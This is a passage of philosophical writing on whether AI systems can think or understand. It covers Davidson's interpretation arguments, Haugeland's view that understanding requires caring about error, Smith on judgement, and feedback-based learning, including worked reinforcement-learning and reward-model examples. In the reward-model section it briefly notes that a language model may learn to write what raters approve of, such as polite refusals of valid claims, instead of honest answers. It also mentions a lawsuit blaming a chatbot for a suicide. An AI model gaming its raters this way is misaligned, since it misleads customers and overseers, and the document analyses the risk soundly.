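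Suppose the customer with the burst pipe had ignored a plumber's warning. One manager thinks it is fair to pay her because the company promised to in its policy. Another thinks it is unfair for careful customers to pay for a careless one. They may agree on every fact about the pipe, the warning and the policy. We could say they have different concepts of fairness, but Lillehammer points out that this wouldn't help, because they would still have to decide which concept to act on.

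Davidson could accept some of this, since he allows that very difficult or unusual moral problems may have no clear answer. But questions about tax and abortion are not unusual, as Lillehammer notes, and informed people still disagree about them. Lillehammer's objection mainly undermines the hope of deriving a substantial shared morality from the requirement of coherence, not the requirement itself.

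### Ludwig's doubts about desire

Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, goes further and doubts that interpretation requires any shared values beyond the norms of rationality. He points out that desires don't match the world in the way beliefs do. People tend to believe that the moon is full when it is full, so we can use the moon to work out what they believe. But people often want soup when there isn't any, so we have to infer their desires by asking which ones would make sense of their actions, given their beliefs. In the Argumenta issue, Pascal Engel adds that desires also form looser patterns than beliefs. Someone who believes that a cloud is passing over the sun presumably also believes that solid-looking things can block light, but someone who wants an ice cream need not want a strawberry one.

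Ludwig responds to *Donald Davidson's Triangulation Argument* (2016), a book by Robert Myers and Claudine Verheggen. Myers, who wrote the half about values, tries to save Davidson's view by replacing desires with normative beliefs (beliefs about what there is reason to do). As beliefs, these should be subject to the principle of charity just as beliefs about the moon are. He connects them to action by arguing that a person's desires generally respond to their normative beliefs.

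Myers's position conflicts with a view that philosophers trace to David Hume. In the simplest version of that view, a desire is a disposition to do whatever one thinks will satisfy it. Myers gives the example of a chess player who wants to win but has no inclination to unnerve her opponent. She wants to win only because she thinks the skills it takes are worth developing, and unnerving people doesn't take those skills.

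Ludwig replies that a better version of Hume's view can explain the chess player's choice. Desires have different weights, and a rational person picks the action with the highest expected value, which we get by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose the player gives developing her skill a value of 10 and winning a value of 4. Fair play offers a 90% chance of developing her skill and a 50% chance of winning, so it scores 9 + 2 = 11. Unnerving her opponent offers a 10% chance of developing her skill and an 80% chance of winning, so it scores 1 + 3.2 = 4.2. She therefore plays fair, and we needn't suppose that a separate belief about what is worthwhile controls her desires, because for Ludwig's Humean that belief just expresses one of them.

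The sum explains what she does, but in my numbers unnerving her opponent still has some value, whereas Myers's player sees no value in it. A Humean could give winning that way a value of zero. Myers would then say that it has no value for her because of what she believes about skill. The example doesn't clearly favour either side.

The two also disagree about what Davidson thought. Ludwig quotes a 1978 essay in which Davidson treats evaluative judgements as expressions of desire, and finds no sign that he later changed his mind. Hurley (2020), in *Davidson's Debt to Anscombe*, offers a third reading, on which evaluative judgements partly make up desires. The disagreement matters because, if normative beliefs only express desires, the case for expecting agreement in beliefs doesn't carry over to them.

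### The replies of Myers and Verheggen

Even if normative beliefs are independent of desires, Ludwig doubts that we must share other people's normative beliefs to understand them. We think it wrong to stick pins in people because it hurts them and because we hold a principle against causing needless harm. We observe only the pins and the pain. Other people might use a word to guide their conduct as we use "wrong", but apply it by different principles. We could notice this and translate the word without agreeing with them.

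In *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Paul Hurley*, Myers accepts that Davidson's argument extends to normative beliefs only if those beliefs answer to properties that are both normative and causal. The wrongness of sticking pins in people would have to help cause the belief that it is wrong, much as rain helps cause the belief that it is raining. Myers thinks Davidson had good reason to welcome this view, which treats values as part of the natural world without reducing them to anything else.

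Critics will say that the pain and our principles already explain the belief. Davidson discusses a similar complaint from the philosopher Simon Blackburn, that values "just sit on top" of the natural features of things and explain nothing. He answers that colours also depend on more basic physical properties, yet we use them to explain things. This shows that a property can depend on others and still explain something. Whether wrongness is such a property is still disputed.

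Verheggen (2020), in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller*, answers Ludwig's doubts about triangulation, the subject of the other half of the book. Triangulation is the idea that a thought gets a definite subject only when people respond to the same thing and to each other. In the book she imagines a creature that has always lived alone and finds no berries on a bush. It might conclude that the bush is now empty or that this is a different bush. She argues that whatever it concludes will seem right to it, whereas two creatures who disagree about the bush have to settle the matter between them.

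Ludwig objects that a lone creature's mistakes have consequences too. He also imagines an exact physical duplicate of you that forms by chance on a desert island. It builds shelters, looks for berries and spells out "HELP" in stones. He argues that if all this isn't enough to determine what the duplicate thinks, adding a second duplicate for it to talk to won't be enough either.

Even if Verheggen is right that a thinker needs company, two people can agree about which bush they are looking at and still disagree about whether to share the berries. How far triangulation extends is unsettled. Fergestad (2026), in *Triangulation and Ethics*, asks whether an idea with a mainly epistemological purpose can cover ethics, and notes that Davidson rarely, if ever, wrote about ethics directly.

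### A consistently cruel agent

Ludwig's last objection is a thought experiment. A group of sociopaths moves to an island and runs a society on sociopathic principles. Their children are sociopaths too, and over the generations the islanders lose most of our moral vocabulary. Ludwig thinks visitors would have no great difficulty understanding them, and would find that the islanders shared their norms about evidence and self-interest but not their moral beliefs.

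Davidson could reply that the islanders would share many of our other values. They would presumably eat when hungry, keep out of the rain and dislike being cheated. That is a lot of agreement in his wide sense of "evaluation", and it may be all that interpretation needs, even though none of it is moral agreement.

A consistently cruel person would also meet the requirement of largely coherent values. A torturer might always prefer the outcome in which his victims suffer more. His preferences would contain no cycles, and he could have accurate beliefs about what hurts and choose his methods accordingly. He would horrify us because we would understand him so well. Lillehammer makes a similar point about two characters from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a Nazi and a man who collects saucers of mud. Either could have his strange or appalling desire while his other attitudes make sense.

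Myers's reply would not rule out the torturer as a thinker either. If wrongness is a real property that causes moral beliefs in people who are sensitive to it, the torturer may be insensitive to it and still think, just as a person who cannot tell red from green can still think.

The argument gives fairly good support to the claim that a thinker's evaluations must be somewhat coherent, at least if thoughts are the kind of thing that others can ascribe, but much less to the claim that those evaluations must be moral. An insurance assistant that always put profit first would be easier to interpret than one whose preferences changed with the manager's wording, even if the second wrote kinder letters. Researchers would have to measure whether the choices of actual language models form a stable pattern. Davidson also argues, in his essay on Turing's test, that typed answers alone would not show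 that a machine means anything by its words.

### Uninterpretable, or only to us?

At the end of the 1984 essay, Davidson considers a creature that we could not, even in principle, understand in terms of our own beliefs, values and ways of communicating. He claims that it would be "a creature without what we mean by 'thoughts'", rather than one with thoughts radically different from ours.

The qualification "in principle" matters because people have often failed to understand others who were thinking. Davidson mentions Charles Darwin, who considered the natives of Patagonia simple brutes and their language a series of grunts. Darwin's failure was due to his own ignorance, since Thomas Bridges, a missionary who worked there later in the nineteenth century, discovered that the language had a complex structure and a large vocabulary. Linear A, a script from ancient Crete, is still undeciphered,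 but nobody concludes that the people who wrote it had no thoughts.

The harder case is a creature that no interpreter could understand, even with all possible evidence. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas say in Argumenta that if translation failed completely, we would have no reason to suppose that the creature had thoughts. But that would not give us a reason to deny that it had them. To conclude that it has no thoughts, Davidson needs the further premise that publicly available evidence settles what anyone thinks.

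Ludwig reconstructs an argument for this premise. Language is public, so the evidence for what words mean must be available to any interpreter. Ascribing thoughts is inseparable from interpreting speech, so the evidence for thoughts must be equally public. Ludwig objects that a language has to work among the people who use it, but this doesn't guarantee that outsiders with very different concepts could learn it. He also objects that a creature might think without having a language. Davidson argues that thought requires language, but Ludwig finds that this argument relies on the premise it is supposed to support.

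Without that premise, if we can't interpret a creature, that is evidence that it doesn't think, and the strength of the evidence depends on our attempt to interpret it. If the creature chose at random for years, even when a little thought would have got it food or kept it from injury, we could reasonably conclude that it wasn't thinking. If it built houses, stored food for the winter and traded with its neighbours, but we couldn't understand anything it said, the better conclusion would be that we hadn't yet learned its language.

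## The view that understanding requires caring about being wrong

The American philosopher John Haugeland (1945–2010) argued that a creature's thoughts can be about something only if it cares whether it is getting things wrong. This is a condition on the creature itself, whereas Davidson asked what other people would need in order to find thoughts in it. In "Understanding Natural Language" (1979), Haugeland wrote that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". His argument begins with judgement of correctness, and he later extends it to moral judgement.

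### Original and derivative intentionality

*Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) gives the example of a book that is about Paris because people use its words to mean things. Haugeland calls intentionality, or aboutness, *derivative* when a thing gets it from something else that already has it, and *original* when it doesn't. The out-of-date railway timetable has derivative intentionality. Not all intentionality can be derivative, because then there would be nothing to derive it from. Suppose the insurance assistant writes that the policy excludes burst pipes. For the manager and the customer, that sentence is about the policy. Haugeland's question is whether, for the assistant, it is about the policy too.

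Daniel Dennett, who wrote the 1987 entry with Haugeland, rejected the distinction between original and derived intentionality. He thought natural selection shaped people much as engineers shape machines, so our intentionality is no more original than theirs. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) replies that Dennett's arguments fail to show this about the contents of thoughts. Also, under Haugeland's definition, any intentionality that natural selection gave us would still count as original, because natural selection has no thoughts to pass on. A language model is harder to classify because the program that trains it has no thoughts either, but the training text and many of the ratings come from people who have thoughts.

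### How a claim can fail

Haugeland sets out his argument in an interview with Costas Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006). He thinks that asking how anything can be about anything amounts to asking how it is possible to be right or wrong about things, in a way that depends on the things themselves. If a claim could not be wrong, calling it right would mean nothing.

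His example is science, where a theory rules out some imaginable results and an experiment may produce one of them. He thinks astrology isn't credible because astrologers don't take this risk. For example, a horoscope that predicts "change" on Tuesday rules out almost nothing.

A conflict between theory and result has no effect unless somebody responds to it. Suppose a textbook gives the melting point of a substance as 80°C, but a technician measures 74°C. If she writes down both numbers and does nothing more, and would have done the same whatever the reading, then the reading doesn't count against anything to her. Haugeland concludes that someone who didn't give a damn about such conflicts couldn't be a scientist, and that science depends on people committed to resolving them.

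Haugeland's *Authentic Intentionality* (2002) describes this commitment in more detail. According to a book review from the University of York (2011), the paper distinguishes three levels of self-criticism. The technician can ask whether she took the measurement properly, and whether this is a good way to measure a melting point. If she finds no mistake in either, she can ask whether the theory is wrong.

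In the interview, Haugeland divides responsibility into two kinds. Ordinary responsibility means making theory and observation agree, usually by finding a mistake and fixing it. The deeper kind means facing the possibility that the whole theory may have to be abandoned. He connects this deeper kind with the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's idea of a paradigm shift and with Heidegger's idea of authenticity.

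Two episodes in astronomy illustrate the difference. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause this, and observers found Neptune close to that spot. Ordinary responsibility was enough in this case. Le Verrier later found that Mercury's orbit was also turning slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed, and proposed that unseen matter near the Sun was responsible. Astronomers searched for a planet there for decades without success. In 1915, Albert Einstein explained the discrepancy with a new theory of gravity, so resolving it required giving up Newton's theory.

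Haugeland says that the deeper responsibility is necessary "at least sometimes and in some people". This qualification is sensible, because most people never overturn a theory but can clearly still think about planets. But it also weakens the case against machines. If most of us can rely on a few others to question our theories, a machine working alongside people might rely on them too. Haugeland would then have to show that the machine lacks even ordinary responsibility.

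### Does all knowledge work like science?

Haugeland believed he could make much the same case for common-sense knowledge, though less clearly. The University of York review objects that science needs special procedures because it isn't typical of how we learn. Its example is the immune system. After an infection, the body keeps cells that match the pathogen. The match is no accident, because the body multiplied the cells that fitted, yet no one took responsibility for testing a theory.

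Haugeland could answer that his argument concerns beliefs and assertions, and that an antibody is neither. Animals are a harder case for him. According to the review, he thinks animals and robots have only "ersatz" intentionality, which looks like the real thing but isn't. If a dog digs for its bone in one corner of the garden, finds nothing and tries another, it seems to have been wrong about where the bone was. It seems more reasonable to say that the dog had a simple belief than that it had none because it can't take responsibility for a theory.

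The philosopher Josefa Toribio distinguishes three ways a system can go wrong. It may malfunction. It may work properly but misrepresent something without being responsible for the mistake, which she calls "mindless misrepresentation". Or it may make a "cognitive error", a mistake for which it can bear responsibility. Turing's errors of conclusion could fall into either of the last two groups. The assistant's false sentence about the policy is at least a misrepresentation, and calling it a cognitive error would require showing that the assistant is responsible for it. But since Toribio's categories allow a system to misrepresent the world without being responsible, responsibility looks more like a condition for one kind of error than for all error.

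### From "told" to "ought"

Morality comes into the interview when Pagondiotis asks in what sense a computer can follow a rule. Haugeland answers that people can choose whether to follow the rules they are given, but a computer can't refuse to run whichever program has the highest priority. He calls the idea that a person who refuses an order on grounds of conscience is also just following a higher-priority rule "absurd, and even vile". He thinks that distinguishing what one is told to do from what one ought to do means taking responsibility for one's values and deciding who one is.

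When Pagondiotis asks how this ability relates to intentionality, Haugeland responds with his argument about science. The word "responsibility" therefore covers both the technician who won't ignore the thermometer and a clerk who won't write a dishonest letter. Both hold to a standard that goes beyond their instructions. But Haugeland doesn't argue in the interview that someone capable of the technician's refusal must also be capable of the clerk's.

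Suppose an actuary estimates how often pipes burst. When the claims don't fit her model, she checks the data, then her methods, and finally scraps the model, which she spent ten years building. She has both kinds of responsibility toward the facts about pipes. But she also helps the company cheat its customers, and it never occurs to her to ask whether she should. Haugeland could say that she still has the capacity to ask that question, even if she never uses it. That may be true, but it doesn't show that her understanding of pipes depends on the capacity.

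Part of the problem is that "ought" has more than one meaning. The actuary ought to revise her estimate because it is inaccurate, and she ought not to cheat customers because cheating is morally wrong. If Haugeland means only that a thinker must be able to tell what it has been told from what it ought to believe, his claim follows fairly naturally from his argument about science. But that is the ability to judge whether a belief is correct, and the claim that a thinker must also be able to tell moral right from wrong needs a further argument.

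Haugeland's contrast between people and computers is also less clear than it looks. A chatbot can refuse a manager's request while its hardware carries out every step of its program, just as a clerk can refuse while her neurons obey the laws of physics. Haugeland would need to explain why we should judge the machine by its lowest level and the clerk by her highest, especially as he insists, in reply to the philosopher John Searle, that a whole system might understand what its processor doesn't. Still, the chatbot's refusal doesn't prove that it takes responsibility, because its developers may have trained it to refuse.

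### Smith on reckoning and judgement

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, developed Haugeland's idea into a contrast between two kinds of intelligence, reckoning and judgment. In the abstract of his talk *Reckoning and Judgment*, he describes reckoning as the calculative rationality that computers excel at. He applies the term to both older AI programs, which drew long chains of inferences from a few facts, and newer ones, which find weak patterns across huge numbers of variables.

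Smith credits the newer systems with a real advance. People divide the world into objects and properties in ways that depend partly on their interests and culture, which he calls "registering" the world. Older programs had these divisions built in. Newer ones can learn some of them, and they keep details that a label such as "apple" leaves out. But he thinks the newer systems still only manipulate the representations they receive.

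In Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, Smith explains what is missing with the example of a cup of coffee. Suppose the cup on his desk seems to leap two inches into the air by itself. He wouldn't believe it. He would suspect that he had blinked, that someone had bumped the desk, or that there was an earthquake. Because he knows that cups don't do this, he would treat the appearance as a sign of a mistake and try to find it. He might even conclude that his way of registering the world needs replacing. The article asks several things of a system with judgement:

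- It must be able to tell appearance from reality, so that it can doubt its own inputs.
- It must defer to reality when the two conflict.
- It must have something at stake, which means being vulnerable to real threats and caring about what it is thinking about.
- It must hold its way of registering the world to account, as well as the particular things it registers.

The coffee cup illustrates the first two requirements well, but a program could meet them in this case by reckoning. Suppose the program assigns a probability of one in a trillion to a cup leaping by itself, and one in a thousand to a blink or bump at that moment. If either would produce the same appearance, the program should rate the blink or bump a billion times more likely. It would then reject the leap for much the same reason Smith does.

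Smith's better reply is that somebody has to choose the list of possibilities. He says no model of the world captures everything relevant, so a system also has to notice when its list is inadequate. This is a serious difficulty for a program with a fixed list. It could notice that every explanation on the list fits badly, but that wouldn't give it a better one. Still, what the program lacks is the ability to invent and test new explanations, and it isn't obvious that a system has to care about anything to do that.

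Smith's case for stakes is weaker. Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, a review of his book, says that someone needs a stake in an outcome to be accountable for a decision about it, and that Smith thinks judgement requires such a stake too. But someone can judge well without being accountable. A retired engineer looking at photographs of a bridge in another country may see that it is unsafe, though she will never cross it and nobody will blame her if she is wrong. Stakes can also make judgement worse, as when a scientist defends a failed theory because her career depends on it. A stake in finding the truth does help, but it is closer to a commitment than to a vulnerability.

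Smith also presents judgement as a foundation for ethics and illustrates this with childcare. A child left in charge might allow a catastrophe and then protest, "But I did everything you said!" We want a babysitter who will break the rule about staying indoors if the house catches fire. To do that, the babysitter must understand what the rule is for and also care about the children, since a malicious babysitter could understand the rule and still leave them inside.

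Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, calls Smith's conception "highly idealized", though she allows that it may be the right standard for intelligence. Smith says that humans have judgement "at their best", which makes judgement an odd minimum for understanding. A man who believes his horoscope and never questions how he sees the world still understands what a cup of coffee is.

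### What caring might be

Neither argument can be tested until we know what "giving a damn" means. It might be a feeling. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes on Haugeland, says that computers have no sense of self that experience could enlarge or diminish. It argues that some stories make sense only to someone who knows guilt, shame or embarrassment, and that someone translating a story into German may need to understand why an episode is embarrassing. It is plausible that understanding a story about embarrassment requires such feelings, but much less plausible that understanding melting points does.

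If caring has to be felt, the argument becomes one about consciousness, and we can't apply it to a machine until we settle whether the machine can feel anything. Feelings also play little part in Haugeland's account of science. A technician who is distraught about the 74°C reading but never checks it does nothing to resolve the conflict, while a colleague who investigates every discrepancy helps resolve it even if she stays calm.

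That suggests that caring is a disposition to notice conflicts, trace them to their source and revise whatever is at fault. A machine could in principle have this disposition. The University of York review similarly says that someone might program a machine to carry out the criticism that scientists do. Some aircraft computers already do a little of this by comparing three sensors and ignoring the odd one out. Their checking is limited, because if two sensors freeze at the same wrong value, the computer will ignore the one that works. A machine with the full disposition would look for the cause of the disagreement and might reject the rule. Researchers can measure how well current AI systems recognise their own mistakes.

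Haugeland would probably say that this leaves out what is personal about responsibility. He thought scientists who give up a whole discipline also risk their sense of who they are. But that risk explains why giving up a theory is hard, not why scientists must take it for their theories to be about anything. Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit would have been just as much about Mercury if he had risked nothing personally.

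Caring could also be a social status, which a person has because others treat her as answerable for what she says. Higgins argues that Heidegger and Jean-Paul Sartre treat recognition by others as central to being human, and that this is a nearly insurmountable obstacle to humanlike AI. Recognition may well help to form a human self. But if understanding were itself a status, people could remove it by refusing to grant it. Slave societies often denied enslaved people the right to testify or make contracts, yet those people still understood their situation. Likewise, a law making chatbots liable for their statements would not teach them anything about insurance.

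Dumouchel (2019), in *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise*, gives another account, based on the body, of what machines lack. A person knows where a chair is partly because she wants to sit on it or avoid walking into it. He thinks that even when she only looks up the time of a bus, she is involved in what she knows in a way that an artificial system doing the same task is not. This resembles the enactive view that standards of success must come from a system's own needs. Dumouchel admits that people are involved only indirectly in more abstract knowledge, such as knowledge of how Hobbes influenced Spinoza. If indirect involvement is enough for knowledge of this kind, it is unclear how much involvement understanding requires.

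### Haugeland and language models

Haugeland first made his case against what he called Good Old-Fashioned AI, programs that manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. *What Hegel Has to Teach Us About AI* (Blog of the APA, 2023) notes that such criticisms can seem outdated now that neural networks learn from data. In *Haugeland's understanding*, Lemelin (2025) rereads "Understanding Natural Language" through Heidegger to argue that the criticisms still apply to language models.

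In his 1979 essay, Haugeland describes four ways that making sense of something depends on a larger whole. A chess move makes sense only within the rules and the rest of the game. A sentence may depend on common sense. To understand "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet", the reader has to know that people hang up wet raincoats to dry. A detective story depends on the whole situation, because a remark in an early chapter may mean something different once we suspect the butler. Haugeland thinks understanding also depends on the reader, who must care about who she is over the course of her life. He claims that only someone like that can care about guilt, self-respect or death, and that only such a being can read.

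Lemelin concedes that today's language models appear to meet the first three conditions. ChatGPT correctly told him that the raincoat was wet, and researchers have accepted that language models defeated the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test built from similarly ambiguous sentences. One might therefore think that the models need only the fourth condition, a sense of self, to understand.

Lemelin rejects this picture, which he calls "additive", in favor of a "transformative" one. He adapts it from the philosopher Matthew Boyle's view that reason changes what human perception is, rather than being added to the perception we share with animals. On Lemelin's view, caring changes what it is to follow rules, use common sense or anticipate a plot. He connects these three abilities with the present, past and future, which Heidegger thought were united by a person's care for her own life. A person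 who cares in this way can also face the collapse of her whole way of making sense of things, as a scientist does in a crisis. Lemelin concludes that language models have no world that could collapse in this way, so their processing of text isn't reading.

This position is coherent, and it could be true even if two systems give the same answers. Different abilities can produce the same result, as remembering a phone number and looking it up do. In that example we can describe the difference and test for it, for instance by taking away the phone book, but Lemelin doesn't offer a comparable test for caring. He mentions the "demonstrated indifference" of language models and cites a lawsuit in which a mother blamed a chatbot for her son's suicide. If the allegation is true, it shows that the product was dangerous, but not that the system couldn't understand what it was reading, because callous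 people can understand vulnerable people well enough and still say terrible things to them.

Epoché Magazine (2023) draws a more practical conclusion from the same slogan: we shouldn't trust software with life-and-death decisions if it doesn't care about the outcome. Indifference would be a reason for caution even if the software understood everything it was told, just as it would be in a surgeon.

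In 1979 Haugeland wrote that machines lack personality "at present", and so have nothing that matters to them. By 2006 he had become confident that computational machines cannot take responsibility. Dumouchel is closer to Haugeland's earlier view. He attributes the limits of today's systems to how people have chosen to build them, and leaves open whether future systems could be more like us.

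## The view that correction through feedback can amount to understanding

If caring about errors just means finding and fixing them, a machine might do it without feelings, personal risk or moral judgement. The argument that such a machine could understand something draws on work about purpose, learning and error. Much of that work had a narrower aim than explaining understanding, so the argument is missing some steps.

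### Purpose as steering

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to explain purpose in a way that applies equally to animals and machines. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device for forecasting where an enemy plane would be when a shell arrived.

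"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else. A clock's designer had a purpose, but the clock's hands aren't moving towards a final condition. A target-seeking torpedo is, and it gets there by negative feedback, which means that the remaining error controls what it does next. If the target is 10 degrees to the left, the torpedo turns left, and it turns less as the gap closes.

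Feedback can make an error grow if the correction is too strong. A torpedo that corrects half its error each time goes from 10 degrees off to 5 and then 2.5. One that turns by two and a half times its error goes from 10 degrees off on one side to 15 on the other and then 22.5 on the first. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare these growing swings to those of patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain. When these patients bring a glass of water to their mouths, their hands shake more and more widely.

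Rosenblueth and colleagues also distinguish steering from prediction. An amoeba moves towards whatever attracts it, while a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict two paths, the target's and the stone's. They suggest that humans may differ from other mammals partly in how many such predictions they can combine.

The essay shows that we can describe a machine as pursuing a goal without supposing that it has a mind or that the future causes the past. The torpedo needs no understanding to pursue a goal in this sense, and the essay doesn't claim that it has any.

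### Turing's child machine

A torpedo's errors change its course but not how it will steer next time. Turing wanted a machine whose errors would have lasting effects. He proposed to program something like a child's mind and educate it, instead of programming an adult mind. A reward signal would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and a punishment signal would make it less likely to. He pointed out that these definitions don't presuppose any feelings in the machine. He had built one such machine and taught it a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox to call the experiment a success.

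Turing thought that rewards and punishments could be only part of teaching a machine, because they carry so little information. Ten yes-or-no signals can pick out one possibility from at most 1,024. He joked that a child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be very sore by the end. He therefore also wanted "unemotional" channels through which the teacher could give the machine orders in a language. Developers of language models now combine methods in a similar way, with most of the information coming from text and much less from ratings.

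He also expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside the machine, and he described learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher or some other criterion. This is a problem for the view that feedback can produce understanding, because a pupil can learn to satisfy her teacher by learning what the teacher likes to hear instead of the subject.

### Looking for something that isn't there

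The 1943 definition of a goal involves a relation to some other object. That works for torpedoes, but an explorer can spend years looking for a city that never existed. No signals from the city can steer him. To make sense of his search, we need to say that something in him is about a city and is mistaken.

The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the 1943 definitions on several grounds. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* that he seemed to object to nearly everything in their paper. Whoever was right, feedback alone doesn't explain how a state can be about something and wrong about it.

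The philosophers Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan tried to explain this using the idea of a function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) introduces the problem with a woman called Joan, who mistakes a small fox for a cat. If a mental state is about whatever causes it, then Joan's state must mean "a cat or a small fox", because cats usually cause it but a fox did this time. Joan would then be right, and by the same reasoning every other mistake would also count as correct.

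Dretske starts with what he calls indicating. Roughly, a state indicates that there is a cat only if there is one and, under the right background conditions, the state guarantees it. A state can't indicate wrongly, because if it occurs without a cat, it doesn't indicate one. But a state can have the *function* of indicating cats and fail to perform it, just as a damaged heart still has the function of pumping blood. On the usual version of this theory, a thing's function is whatever things of its kind were selected for. Besides natural selection, Dretske allows selection through conditioning, which can give an animal such functions during its life.

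Millikan looks at who uses a signal as well as who produces it. Suppose monkeys run for cover when one of them gives a certain call. In Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016), the call is true when running for cover would help the listeners survive. If there is nothing to hide from, the call is false, even if the caller's eyes and throat work perfectly.

On this theory, the insurance assistant could make errors that don't depend on how a reader interprets its output. If training strengthened a state inside the network because that state helped it answer correctly when a policy covered the damage, the state would have the function of indicating cover. If the state then became active for a policy that excluded the damage, it would misrepresent that policy. Haugeland would object that nobody in the machine takes responsibility for the mistake, but the theory doesn't require anyone to.

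It is hard to say what the training selected for. If the raters always checked the policy, "the policy covers this" and "the raters will accept that the policy covers this" would have been true in the same cases, and the state could represent either. The same problem arises for the monkeys, whose call might mean "eagle" or just "danger from above". When two descriptions have always been true in the same cases, that history doesn't obviously favour one of them.

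The standard a function sets is also not a moral one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supporters of these theories regard functional norms as descriptive, so the norms don't imply anything about what anyone ought to do. If an insurer trained a network to spot customers who wouldn't appeal against a refusal, a state of the network that reliably detected them would be performing its function well.

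### One learning step

Reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program learns from rewards, makes Turing's proposal precise. Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward of 1 whenever it delivers a parcel. It stores a value for each place, which estimates the reward it can expect from there, with later rewards counting for less. It currently values a corridor at 0.5. It moves from the corridor to the loading bay, which it values at 0.8, and gets no reward on the way. If it discounts future value by a factor of 0.9 per step, the error in its estimate for the corridor is:

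reward + 0.9 × next value − current value = 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22

The corridor has turned out better than the robot's estimate. The robot doesn't correct the whole error at once, because one trip may be unusual. With a learning rate of 0.1, it makes a tenth of the correction:

new value = 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.522

If the robot keeps making this trip and the loading bay's value stays at 0.8, the corridor's value will approach 0.72, reaching about 0.69 after twenty such trips. If the robot had instead reached a dead end valued at 0.2, the error would have been 0.18 − 0.5 = −0.32, and the corridor's value would have fallen to 0.468.

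The robot estimates the corridor's value without being told it, by checking one of its estimates against another that may also be wrong. The estimates are connected to the world because some steps end in an actual delivery, which earns a reward. These rewards correct the values of the last places on the route, which are then used to correct the values of earlier ones.

So the robot distinguishes better from worse by a standard, and it revises its estimates when they don't meet that standard. This is evaluation in a modest sense, and the estimates can be wrong in a fairly ordinary way. But the engineer chose the standard. If she had subtracted a point for each delivery instead of adding one, the robot would have learned to avoid deliveries through the same two lines of arithmetic. The standard isn't moral either, since the calculation would be the same if the parcels contained stolen medicine.

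### Learning from comparisons

It is hard to write down a reward for a good letter, so developers of language models often ask people which of two answers they prefer. They then train a second network, a reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. A common formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If the first answer scores 2 and the second scores 1:

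P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(2 − 1)) ≈ 0.73

The reward model therefore predicts a 73% chance that a rater will prefer the first answer. If the rater does, training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the rater prefers the second, training narrows the gap by almost three times as much, because the prediction was further off. These changes balance when 73% of raters choose the first answer, so a gap of 1 effectively records how people voted. The developers then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers.

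The 73% is a prediction about raters, not the probability that the first answer is better. The scores also don't show whether either answer is acceptable, because scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%. If two letters both refuse a valid claim, and raters who haven't seen the policy prefer the more polite one, the reward model will learn to score that letter higher, even though neither is acceptable.

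If more careful raters read the policy and marked dishonest letters down, their scores would follow honesty fairly closely, and the language model might learn to write honest letters. The standard would then have moral content. But the comparisons wouldn't show whether the model had learned to be honest or to produce what those raters approve of.

### How much feedback is enough?

A thermostat pursues a goal in the 1943 sense, because the difference between the room's temperature and the set temperature controls the furnace. But hardly anyone would say that it understands heating. It would understand no more if it checked the room a thousand times a second instead of once a minute. A person, however, may understand a heating manual after reading it once, without anyone correcting her.

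It matters more what the feedback changes. In an ordinary thermostat, it only switches the furnace on and off. A better device might learn that the house takes forty minutes to warm up and start earlier on cold mornings. An even better one might detect that the room is getting colder with the furnace running, infer that somebody has opened a window, and stop wasting fuel. If it could also tell an open window from a broken furnace in a house it had never controlled, it would have states that were about windows and furnaces and helped it handle new cases correctly. I see little reason to deny that it would understand something about heating houses, though it would understand nothing else.

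Beni and Friston (2024) propose distinguishing kinds of goal-directedness by "temporal thickness", roughly how far through time a system's model of the world extends. This fits the difference between the amoeba and the cat. But a model that extends far through time doesn't help if it is poor. A program that plans a year's heating from a fixed table can't adjust when someone opens a window.

Language models complicate the question, because developers usually stop adjusting a model's parameters before people use it. Feedback can still change what the model does within a conversation. If the assistant drafts a refusal, looks up the policy, finds a conflict and rewrites the letter, information about its own output has changed its next action. The lesson won't carry over to the next conversation unless something stores it. A person with severe amnesia is in a similar position, and we don't conclude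 that she can't understand the conversation she is having.

### A standard from outside

Enactive theories hold that perceiving and thinking are ways a creature deals with its surroundings, rather than the processing of information it passively receives. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) use these theories to criticise current AI, including reinforcement learning, which Sutton helped to found.

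They ask whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour and whether its criteria for success come from the system itself. In their view, a program that learns from labelled examples meets neither condition, because it depends on the labels to determine whether it was right. A control system such as a thermostat can measure how close it is to its target at each moment, and a reinforcement learner can also assess an action by what it led to later. But somebody else chose the thermostat's target and the learner's reward.

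For an organism, by contrast, success and failure arise from its need to stay alive. Sugar is good for a bacterium because the bacterium would die without food. Nothing comparable happens to the delivery robot if the parcel never arrives.

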